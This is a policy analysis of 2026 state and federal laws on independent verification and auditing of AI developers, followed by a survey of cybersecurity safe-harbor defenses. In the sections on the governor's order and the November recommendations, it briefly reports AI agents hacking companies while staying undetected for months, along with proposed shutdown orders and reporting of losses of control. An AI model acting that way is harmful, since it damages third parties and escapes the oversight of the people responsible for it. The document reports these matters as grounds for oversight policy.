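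The enacted law reflects part of Bennett's point, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An accountant checks a company's books against detailed rules that every other company uses, and no comparable rules exist for dangerous AI abilities. But covered AI audits address an easier question, whether a company has the controls that a state law requires, and an auditor can often answer it from the law and the company's records.

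### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot and so must by law have a protocol for suicidal users. In March 2029 it hires a registered auditor, which the state has also designated as an IVO, to check that it complies. The auditor finds that the protocol works well in English but that nobody has tested it in Spanish. It lists this as a deficiency and recommends testing, which the company puts off. In October the chatbot fails to respond properly to a Spanish-speaking user in crisis. The user is seriously injured, and the family sues.

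Section 8898.4 keeps the July draft's clause on lawsuits, which makes a company's audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, but only if the audit followed a standard "identified" under SB 813. The jury can give the audit some weight and still find against the company.

It is unclear which standards count. The clause had an obvious meaning when a commission was going to publish the standards, but the agency now publishes only criteria for choosing IVOs. The agency must identify existing standards as it writes those criteria, and a court might accept any standard it identifies. A court might instead decide that the agency had identified only ways to judge auditors, not standards for judging AI. Even then, the judge could admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence, so the clause gives the company little that it did not already have.

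The family can also use the audit, because its lawyers can demand the report before trial. The report shows that the company knew about the gap in March and had done nothing by October, which is probably stronger evidence than the fact that the company paid for an audit. If the report had found no problems, the lawyers would have checked the limitations section to see whether the auditor had ever looked at conversations in Spanish.

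The auditor's status as an IVO does not change the legal rule, because the clause on lawsuits does not mention IVOs. Designation adds little in court beyond possibly making the auditor more believable to jurors. Neither law gives the family a right to sue the auditor, although they could try to sue under ordinary law.

If the company had never hired an auditor, it would not have broken SB 813, which creates no liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. The family could still argue that a careful company would have had its protocol checked. But a company's lawyer considering this example may well conclude that a frank audit is a legal risk, and that the company should either fix everything an auditor finds or not hire one. The incentive to commission a thorough audit therefore has to come mainly from customers, investors and insurers.

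### The governor's deadlines

On September 18, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom moved up most of their deadlines in Executive Order N-9-26. The order cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
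| Auditor registry, fees and a way to report misconduct | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on covered AI audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, before either of the new dates. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, could change those dates but not the deadlines in the laws.

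The order also asked the agency to recommend changes to existing law by November 16, including whether IVOs should check what AI companies already tell the state. In 2025 the California Legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires large frontier developers, the bigger companies that train the most capable models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

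SB 53 does not require an outside organization to check the filings. In his order, Newsom asked about having IVOs verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that an IVO had judged adequate. Read literally, that would let an IVO choose the standards it checks against. In its answer, the agency left the choice of standards to the state.

### The November 2026 recommendations

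The agency's 85-page report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", proposes replacing voluntary checks on the most powerful AI with compulsory ones. Four outside experts advised on it, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026): Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had proposed regulatory markets. The plan is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than any version of SB 813 was, because it is compulsory and the state sets the requirements.

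The state would write minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, which developers would have to meet during training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that regulators would receive the IVOs' findings without redactions, whereas SB 813 does not require IVOs to report their findings at all. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains that the burden of proving compliance would shift to developers, and that a court could make such proof a condition of developing a model further.

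The report leaves open who picks the IVO. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that the legislature consider having state officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Assignment would remove the developer's power to drop a strict IVO, but it would also remove most of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark relied on to produce cheaper and better methods, and the agency would have to judge quality itself. Selection and payment matter most for an IVO's independence, and the report leaves both to the legislature, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, noted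 in *What they are saying* (2026), a page of endorsements from the governor's office.

Each developer would need a tested plan for switching off its models, and an IVO would check the plan. The state could order an immediate shutdown only if a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe and its developer did not act. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

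The other proposals include:

- cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and covering losses of control even if nobody is hurt;
- making companies report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research, and letting the state cap that share;
- extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees;
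- adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

The report covers only catastrophic risk. CalMatters points out that it omits discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health, so it would not help the family suing over the chatbot.

Anthropic, Fathom and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, all welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. A shortage of evaluators could be a bigger obstacle than opposition from the industry. Wiblin, who wants the plan to succeed, concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading developer in depth. If the law required audits before there were enough, the state would have to accept shallow audits or delay enforcement.

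### What still needs legislation

The agency can write IVO criteria and open the registry now. It needs a new law to impose minimum standards, compel audits, order shutdowns, shorten reporting deadlines or cap the use of AI in AI research. On November 23 Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

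The calendar makes that unlikely. The last two-year session ended on November 30, and its unfinished bills died. The new legislature meets on December 7 for an organizing session of about two hours, then recesses until January 4, the day Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that a special session before then was unlikely. As of December 5, 2026, the legislature had acted on none of the recommendations.

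CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that, by Newsom's account, four lawmakers have written bills based on the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. McNerney's proposal would restore the state safety standards removed from SB 813 in August and make evaluations mandatory, which SB 813 never did. Newsom also plans another executive order to let agencies start preparing for laws that have not passed. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin noticed that this list omits the cap on AI research.

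An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Newsom has said that a law from a special session could take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ended. A bill that takes effect on signing needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, though the strictest proposals might not win all of their votes. The agency will publish its criteria for voluntary IVOs in May 2027. Unless one of the faster routes works, no law could require a developer to use an IVO until at least eight months later.

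## Other states and Congress

Illinois already requires outside audits of the largest AI developers, which California's agency only recommended in November. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, two months before Newsom signed California's voluntary scheme. No state had required such audits before, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. But Illinois does not approve the auditors. Bills in Virginia, Ohio and Minnesota called for a state official to license certifiers but did not require companies to use them. The main federal proposal of 2026 would license certifiers and require developers to hire them.

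| Text | Who approves the certifier | Must a developer hire one? | What the certifier judges | Benefit to the developer in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Nobody | Yes, every year | Whether the developer followed the act and its own safety framework | None |
| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | The state's IT agency | No | Whether a system meets the certifier's own definition of acceptable risk | None |
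| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | The Attorney General | No | The same | A presumption that is very hard to overcome |
| Minnesota SF 4636, as introduced | The commissioner of commerce | No | The same | A presumption of unspecified strength |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | A center in the federal Commerce Department | Yes, every six months | Whether the developer complied, and whether its framework is good enough | None |

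### The audit in Illinois

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with section 10 of the act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

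Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Officials do not check these conditions in advance. If a developer hired an unqualified auditor, the Attorney General could presumably argue that the developer had not had the required audit. The penalty for that is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

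The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copying. These limits make sense for material that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor who cannot keep copies may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

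The auditor's report must:

- give a verdict on whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over them;
- describe the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. This is much more disclosure than California requires, since an auditor there reports only to its client. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and DLA Piper points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full text. A public records clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two offices, so the drafters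 evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in an investigation.

### Which auditing standards?

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term in accounting. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines it as the rules for auditing financial statements set by a board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Some of those rules would carry over easily to AI audits, such as the duties to plan the work and gather enough evidence. But the rules give no guidance on how hard a tester should try to make a model misbehave before concluding that it won't.

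The legislature may instead have meant whatever standards competent AI auditors generally accept. Candidates would then include ISO/IEC 42006 and the Institute's attestation standards, which accountants use for reports on matters other than financial statements. This reading fits better with the words "best practices" and with the requirement for technical expertise. But there are few such auditors, so the first ones would largely create the standard they are meant to follow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start gives them about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The act does not direct any agency to settle the question in the meantime.

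Even so, the gap matters less than it seems. As in California's covered AI audits, the auditor checks a company against written requirements. In Illinois, these come from the act and the developer's own framework. If a framework promises that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, and that the company will test each model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can examine the access logs and test records without an agreed theory of AI safety.

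Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested drawing on ISO. His objection applies more strongly to laws that require auditors to judge whether a model is safe. Illinois instead has auditors check developers against their own commitments, so a developer that commits to little can pass more easily. The act requires every framework to be public and to cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But it only requires auditors to recommend better ways of complying, not better thresholds.

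### License bills in Virginia, Ohio and Minnesota

The three bills that would license certifiers closely resemble California's January 2026 draft, in which applicants define acceptable risk and set their own targets. The state could license an applicant that was independent of the AI industry if every element of its plan was adequate. An applicant with a good plan for cyberattack risk and a poor one for medical advice would get a license covering only cyberattack risk.

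The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have given this job to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which would have had to revoke a license if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO failed in an important way to follow it, if the IVO lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The bill also kept harm caused by a verified system as a ground for revocation, which California's final law dropped. That ground is badly drafted. If the agency approved a plan that tolerated one dangerous reply in 10,000 from a medical chatbot, and that one reply injured a patient, the IVO would face revocation even though the chatbot stayed within the approved limit. The agency could let the IVO fix the problem first, but it is hard to see what the IVO would fix.

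None of this became law. Virginia enacted a version of SB 384 that directs a legislative body, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, to study a possible IVO framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has the same revocation grounds and adds a large benefit for companies. If a licensed IVO had verified a system against the risk that caused an injury, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. To overcome the presumption, the injured person would need "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant's misconduct, of a type listed in the bill, was a proximate cause of the injury. That standard is higher than the usual test of more likely than not. The listed types are intentional, willful or reckless misconduct; misleading the IVO; breaking promises or conditions attached to the verification;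 hiding new risks from the IVO; and ignoring a fix it had ordered.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. In the California Senate staff's example of the certified driving software, the family could still win against the fleet company, which recklessly sent out cars with known faults. The family would probably lose against the developer if it had only made a mistake that a careful engineer would have caught. Ohio's presumption is therefore much closer to the complete defense in California's first draft than to the mild presumption that replaced it.

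Ohio would also let an IVO change its standards as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would have six months to object. An IVO could loosen a target in January and verify several models under it, and the Attorney General could reject the change in June. The IVO would then have 30 days to revise its plan and consider whether to reassess those models. In the meantime, the models' developers would apparently keep the presumption.

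The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, has the same rule on changes and nearly the same presumption, but does not specify how a plaintiff overcomes it. A court would have to decide, and its decision could make the presumption very weak or very strong. Both bills are in legislative sessions that end around the turn of the year, and a bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in 2027.

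### Federal proposals

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office describes a licensing system that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center, which could also charge fees.

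A large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but it would also judge whether the developer's framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer could therefore fail for promising too little, which would close the gap Illinois left. The IVO's job would be far more demanding, because it would need a defensible view of how much risk is acceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the center's director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, and that an IVO might have to file a supplement if a model showed unexpected abilities.

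People who suffered losses from a model could not sue the IVO that had audited it. The practical case for this immunity is that few firms would audit a model that might cause a billion-dollar disaster if they could be made to pay for the damage. However, the main penalty for careless work would then be losing the license.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Under this version, an under secretary of commerce would license the outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom, which had sponsored California's SB 813, supported the bill. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman praised the prospect of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

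Trahan then reworked the bill, and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version adds audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It also reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), that bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so public employees would do some of the work that the FRONTIER Act gives to private firms. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Transformer reports that all three proposals would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws.

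Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. As described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

### What preemption would do to state recognition

The June draft would have preempted, or displaced, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, barring states from enforcing them for three years. It would not have applied to generally applicable laws, court-made rules on liability for injury, or rules on how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to most affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

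A scheme like SB 813 would probably have survived, because it sets conditions for certifiers who volunteer and imposes no requirements on developers. Illinois's compulsory audit and the compulsory plan that California's agency proposed in November probably would not have. States could still have approved certifiers, but could not have required frontier developers to use them.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect. Section 9(b) would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But it makes exceptions for state rules on procurement and on companies that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so California could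 still refuse to buy a chatbot that no designated IVO had checked. The bill probably threatens state designation more in practice than in law, because a developer that has to pay a federally licensed IVO has little reason to pay a state-designated one as well, unless the same firm holds both approvals.

In Trahan's November 19 summary, section 9(b) becomes "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws remain in force and weaker ones are preempted. Deciding which law is more protective would be difficult. If the final bill kept the June draft's audits, they would be more frequent than those in Illinois and would examine whether the framework was adequate. Illinois would still have the stronger publication rules, because under the sponsors' summary audit reports go to the federal center and to state attorneys general who ask for them, with no mention of the public. A court comparing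 the laws clause by clause might leave a developer subject to parts of both.

Outright preemption looks unlikely in the near future. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. President Trump, who opposes robust regulation, could veto any bill they pass. At the December panel that Keith covered, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be. If Congress does act,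 it is now more likely to set a floor.

The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces some of them. Neither has produced a court ruling. The pressure may work anyway, since Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026 while suits from the Justice Department and xAI were pending.

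### One model, several certifiers

Suppose Ohio and Minnesota both pass their bills, and a developer wants protection in both states for the same chatbot, which gives three dangerous replies in 1,000 conversations about medicine. If the developer's Ohio IVO allows five and its Minnesota IVO allows one, the chatbot passes only in Ohio. The developer may still sell it in Minnesota because verification is voluntary. If the same bad reply then injures a user in each state, only the Ohio user has to overcome a presumption.

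The Minnesota result could help the Ohio user overcome the presumption if the developer had hidden it from its Ohio IVO and the user's lawyers could show that this contributed to the injury. If the developer had disclosed the result and the Ohio IVO had kept its own target, the presumption would probably stand.

None of the three license bills accepts another state's license. Applicants must describe how they will coordinate with other authorities, but this does not make a certificate valid in another state. Illinois is easier for auditors to enter because any firm that meets its conditions can do the work, including one that California has designated. Illinois will also let a developer comply through federal law if the federal audit and reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own, but it has no such provision for audits under other states' laws. The clause on earlier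 audits in SB 813's July 2026 draft went furthest, but it applied only to the commission that McNerney later removed.

Mutual acceptance would save developers from paying for several versions of the same test. It would also let them choose the most lenient state as well as the most lenient IVO, and a license from that state would carry a presumption against liability everywhere else. A single federal license would avoid both problems if Congress set a high enough standard. Floor preemption would only partly avoid them, because a state with stricter audit rules could keep its own list of certifiers alongside the federal one.

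## Legal defenses for companies that follow private standards

Ohio's AI bill, HB 628, has a precedent in state law. Since November 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized data security standard a defense against lawsuits over stolen data. Several states have copied that law. Colorado and Texas have since written standards into AI laws, in weaker forms.

### Ohio's Data Protection Act

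*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss 2026) traces the law to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. Regulators and state attorneys general investigated for five years, and during settlement talks they kept returning to the question of what counted as reasonable security, which nobody could answer. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, asked a group of private experts how to get companies to adopt good practices. The group thought scaring companies had not worked and proposed an economic incentive instead.

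Suppose thieves copy the names and Social Security numbers of 40,000 customers from an Ohio furniture retailer, and the customers sue for negligence. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the retailer has a complete defense if it shows five things:

1. It had a written security program, kept it up and complied with it.
2. The program covered the type of information that the thieves took.
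3. The program was designed to keep the information confidential and to guard against anticipated threats and unauthorized access.
4. The program reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list.
5. The program's scale suited the company.

This is an affirmative defense, so the retailer has the burden of proof, as Weisbrodt explains in *Bill Analysis*, a staff paper for Ohio's legislators. If the retailer proves the defense, the customers lose their claim even if a careful retailer would have done more.

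The list of frameworks includes NIST's cybersecurity framework and other federal guides, the ISO/IEC 27000 standards on information security, and the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the general frameworks. The law refers to the current version of each text and gives companies a year to adapt to a new one. NIST issued version 2.0 of its framework in February 2024, so companies using the framework had until February 2025 to adapt.

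The fifth condition depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools, so a small furniture shop does not need the same monitoring system as a bank.

A court rather than a certifier decides whether the program conformed, and only after something has gone wrong. The law firm ZwillGen warned that companies may struggle to prove conformity, since NIST's framework has no standard certification process. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard in the ISO family, would be useful evidence, but the law does not make it conclusive. This approach is harder on companies than HB 628, which would let them rely on a certifier's earlier decision, but it means a certifier's mistake does not defeat the customers' claim.

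The defense covers only torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that people can sue over without a contract. Customers can still sue for breach of contract, and the attorney general can still enforce other laws. DeWine's group also wanted protection from the attorney general but could not get it into the bill.

### Utah, Connecticut and Texas

| State | Who can use it | What the company must follow | What it gains | What else can defeat it |
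|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Any business holding personal data | A listed framework | A complete defense to tort claims over poor security | Nothing |
| Utah, 2021 | Any person or organization | A listed framework, or its own program with certain features | A complete defense to claims over poor security, poor response or failure to notify | Ignoring a known threat that led to the breach |
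| Connecticut, 2021 | Any business holding personal data | A listed framework | No punitive damages | Gross negligence, or willful or wanton conduct |
| Texas, 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | A listed or similar framework, with lighter rules for smaller firms | No punitive damages | Nothing |

The Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) lets a company qualify for the defense without using an outside standard if someone coordinates the company's own program, trains the staff, assesses risks and adjusts the procedures.

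Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, the extra sum that a court adds to punish bad conduct. Victims can still recover compensation. The two laws probably have very different effects. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) does not protect companies guilty of gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct. Courts there seldom award punitive damages for anything less, so the law mostly protects companies from a penalty they were unlikely to face anyway. Texas allows punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) has no exception for any of them, so it protects companies in the cases that Connecticut excludes.

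Texas also sets its requirements by headcount. A firm with fewer than 20 employees need only meet "simplified requirements", including password policies and staff training, even if it holds a million medical records. Another clause seems to require every firm to conform to a full framework, which would make the lighter rules pointless, so a court may have to reconcile the two.

By contrast, Iowa's 2023 law gives a company the defense only if it spends at least as much on its cybersecurity program as the most it would probably lose in a breach, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). Few companies will find the defense worth that price.

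### No known court victory, and no measured effect

No court appears to have applied Ohio's defense or any similar one. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers cited no successful use of these defenses in September 2025, and they had good reason to tell clients about one.

Ohio gives companies that follow recognized security standards a defense against data breach suits, but a company must prove that defense with evidence, and many suits end before anyone examines much of it. In *Tucker v. Marietta Area Health Care* (2023), patients sued a hospital system in the US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio after an attack that may have exposed the data of 216,478 people. The judge dismissed the negligence claims regardless of how good the hospital's security was, because Ohio law does not generally allow negligence suits over purely financial losses, and fear of future identity theft was not enough.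 Ohio's defense therefore mostly protects companies from a type of claim that is already hard to win there.

The defense can also be too narrow to end a case. In October 2025 a federal judge in Utah let customers and employees of Academy Mortgage sue over a breach affecting more than 284,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academy Mortgage Customers Advance Suit Over 2023 Data Breach* (2025). Their claims included negligence, breach of implied contract, and violations of consumer laws in California, Washington and Idaho. Even if Academy could use Utah's defense against the negligence claim, it would probably still face the claims under other states' laws.

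Ohio's legislators hoped the law would discourage some lawsuits. It may have done so, but there is no record of unfiled suits.

There also seems to be no study of whether these laws improve security. The closest evidence is about laws that require companies to tell people about breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) compared changes in states that passed such laws with changes in states that had not yet done so, and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. This is weak evidence about a legal defense, which rewards companies instead of exposing them to bad publicity. The same method would be hard to apply to Ohio's law, because a company based anywhere can use the defense if customers sue it in Ohio.

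### Custom and compliance in ordinary negligence law

Ohio's defense reverses an old rule of American negligence law, that an industry cannot decide for itself how careful it must be. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug companies did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device and that courts must ultimately decide how much care is required.

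The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, treats government rules in much the same way. Under section 16, complying with a statute is evidence that a company was careful, but a jury may still find that it should have done more. For example, if a railroad puts up the warning sign that the law requires at a crossing, a jury may still decide that the crossing had enough traffic to need a gate. The reasoning is that legislators usually set a minimum and cannot foresee every situation. The main exception is that a company is not negligent for leaving out a precaution that the law forbids.

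Obeying a binding rule does not normally excuse a company, so a defense for following a voluntary one needs a justification. The best one is that data security often has no detailed binding rule, and that a jury with no technical training may judge a security program mostly by the fact that it failed. The Heritage Foundation (2021) argued that companies that expect to be judged this way may delay responding to threats, or keep old but proven systems instead of trying better ones. In *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor?*, Cronin (2025) prefers the ordinary standard of reasonableness, which nearly every state and federal regulator already uses.

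Plaintiffs can also use private standards. Suppose the furniture retailer kept its customers' Social Security numbers unencrypted, although its chosen framework called for encryption. The customers can tell the jury that the industry knew about this precaution and thought it practical. Departing from a private standard is only evidence of negligence, but violating a safety law often establishes carelessness by itself, so a private standard can become much more useful to plaintiffs once a regulation incorporates it. Either way, plaintiffs must still show that the lapse caused their loss. If the thieves had tricked an employee into opening the files, encryption might have made no difference.

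Ohio's legislature tried to keep its law from helping plaintiffs. The act is not meant to create a minimum standard, and nobody may read it to impose liability on a company without a qualifying program. Customers who sue can still cite the framework itself, as they could before 2018. In *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects these laws to influence what courts treat as baseline security, which would make it harder for companies that ignore the listed frameworks to defend themselves.

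### AI laws in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state AI law to give private standards a role in judging a company's conduct. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, and it required developers and deployers (the companies that use such systems) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It named standards in two places:

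- A deployer that met the law's specific requirements enjoyed a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. One requirement was a risk management program, which the state would judge in light of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.
- A company that had broken the law had an affirmative defense if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognized alternative.

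Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so neither provision would have stopped a rejected job applicant from suing under ordinary discrimination law.

No company used either provision. The legislature moved the original act's starting date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but retains disclosure and recordkeeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Without a duty of reasonable care, a presumption of reasonable care no longer served a purpose. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and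 Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It mostly bans building or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can sue under it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company also escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the agency's AI framework, or with another recognized framework. But a company that finds the violation through user feedback or adversarial testing is protected without following any framework. Following a standard therefore adds little protection, especially since a company usually breaks the law only if it intended harm.

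These two laws are much more cautious than the Ohio and Minnesota bills and the defense that California abandoned in SB 813, all of which would affect lawsuits by injured people.

### What victims give up

A legal defense leads some companies to adopt a standard, but the people those companies harm lose the right to compensation. Whether people at risk are better off overall depends on how much harm the standard prevents.

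Suppose the furniture retailer has a 10 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost its customers $5 million. On average they would recover 30 percent of their losses through lawsuits and settlements. A security program costs the retailer $100,000 a year.

| | No program, ordinary law | Good standard, with a defense | Weak standard, with a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach | 10% | 6% | 8% |
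| Customers' expected losses | $500,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected compensation | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Losses that customers bear | $350,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |

Under ordinary law, even the good program would reduce the retailer's expected payments by only $60,000, so it would not buy one. A defense saves it the whole $150,000, so it buys whichever program earns the defense. The customers gain $50,000 a year if the standard is good and lose $50,000 if it is weak. In general, they gain only if the standard cuts their losses by a larger percentage than the percentage they would have recovered in court. (The example ignores the chance that having a program would help the retailer in an ordinary negligence case, which would make the defense less necessary.)

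The recovery rate for stolen data is probably low, as *Tucker* suggests, so victims give up little. But a low rate also makes the defense a weak incentive. If customers recovered only 10 percent, the defense would save the retailer $50,000, half the cost of the program.

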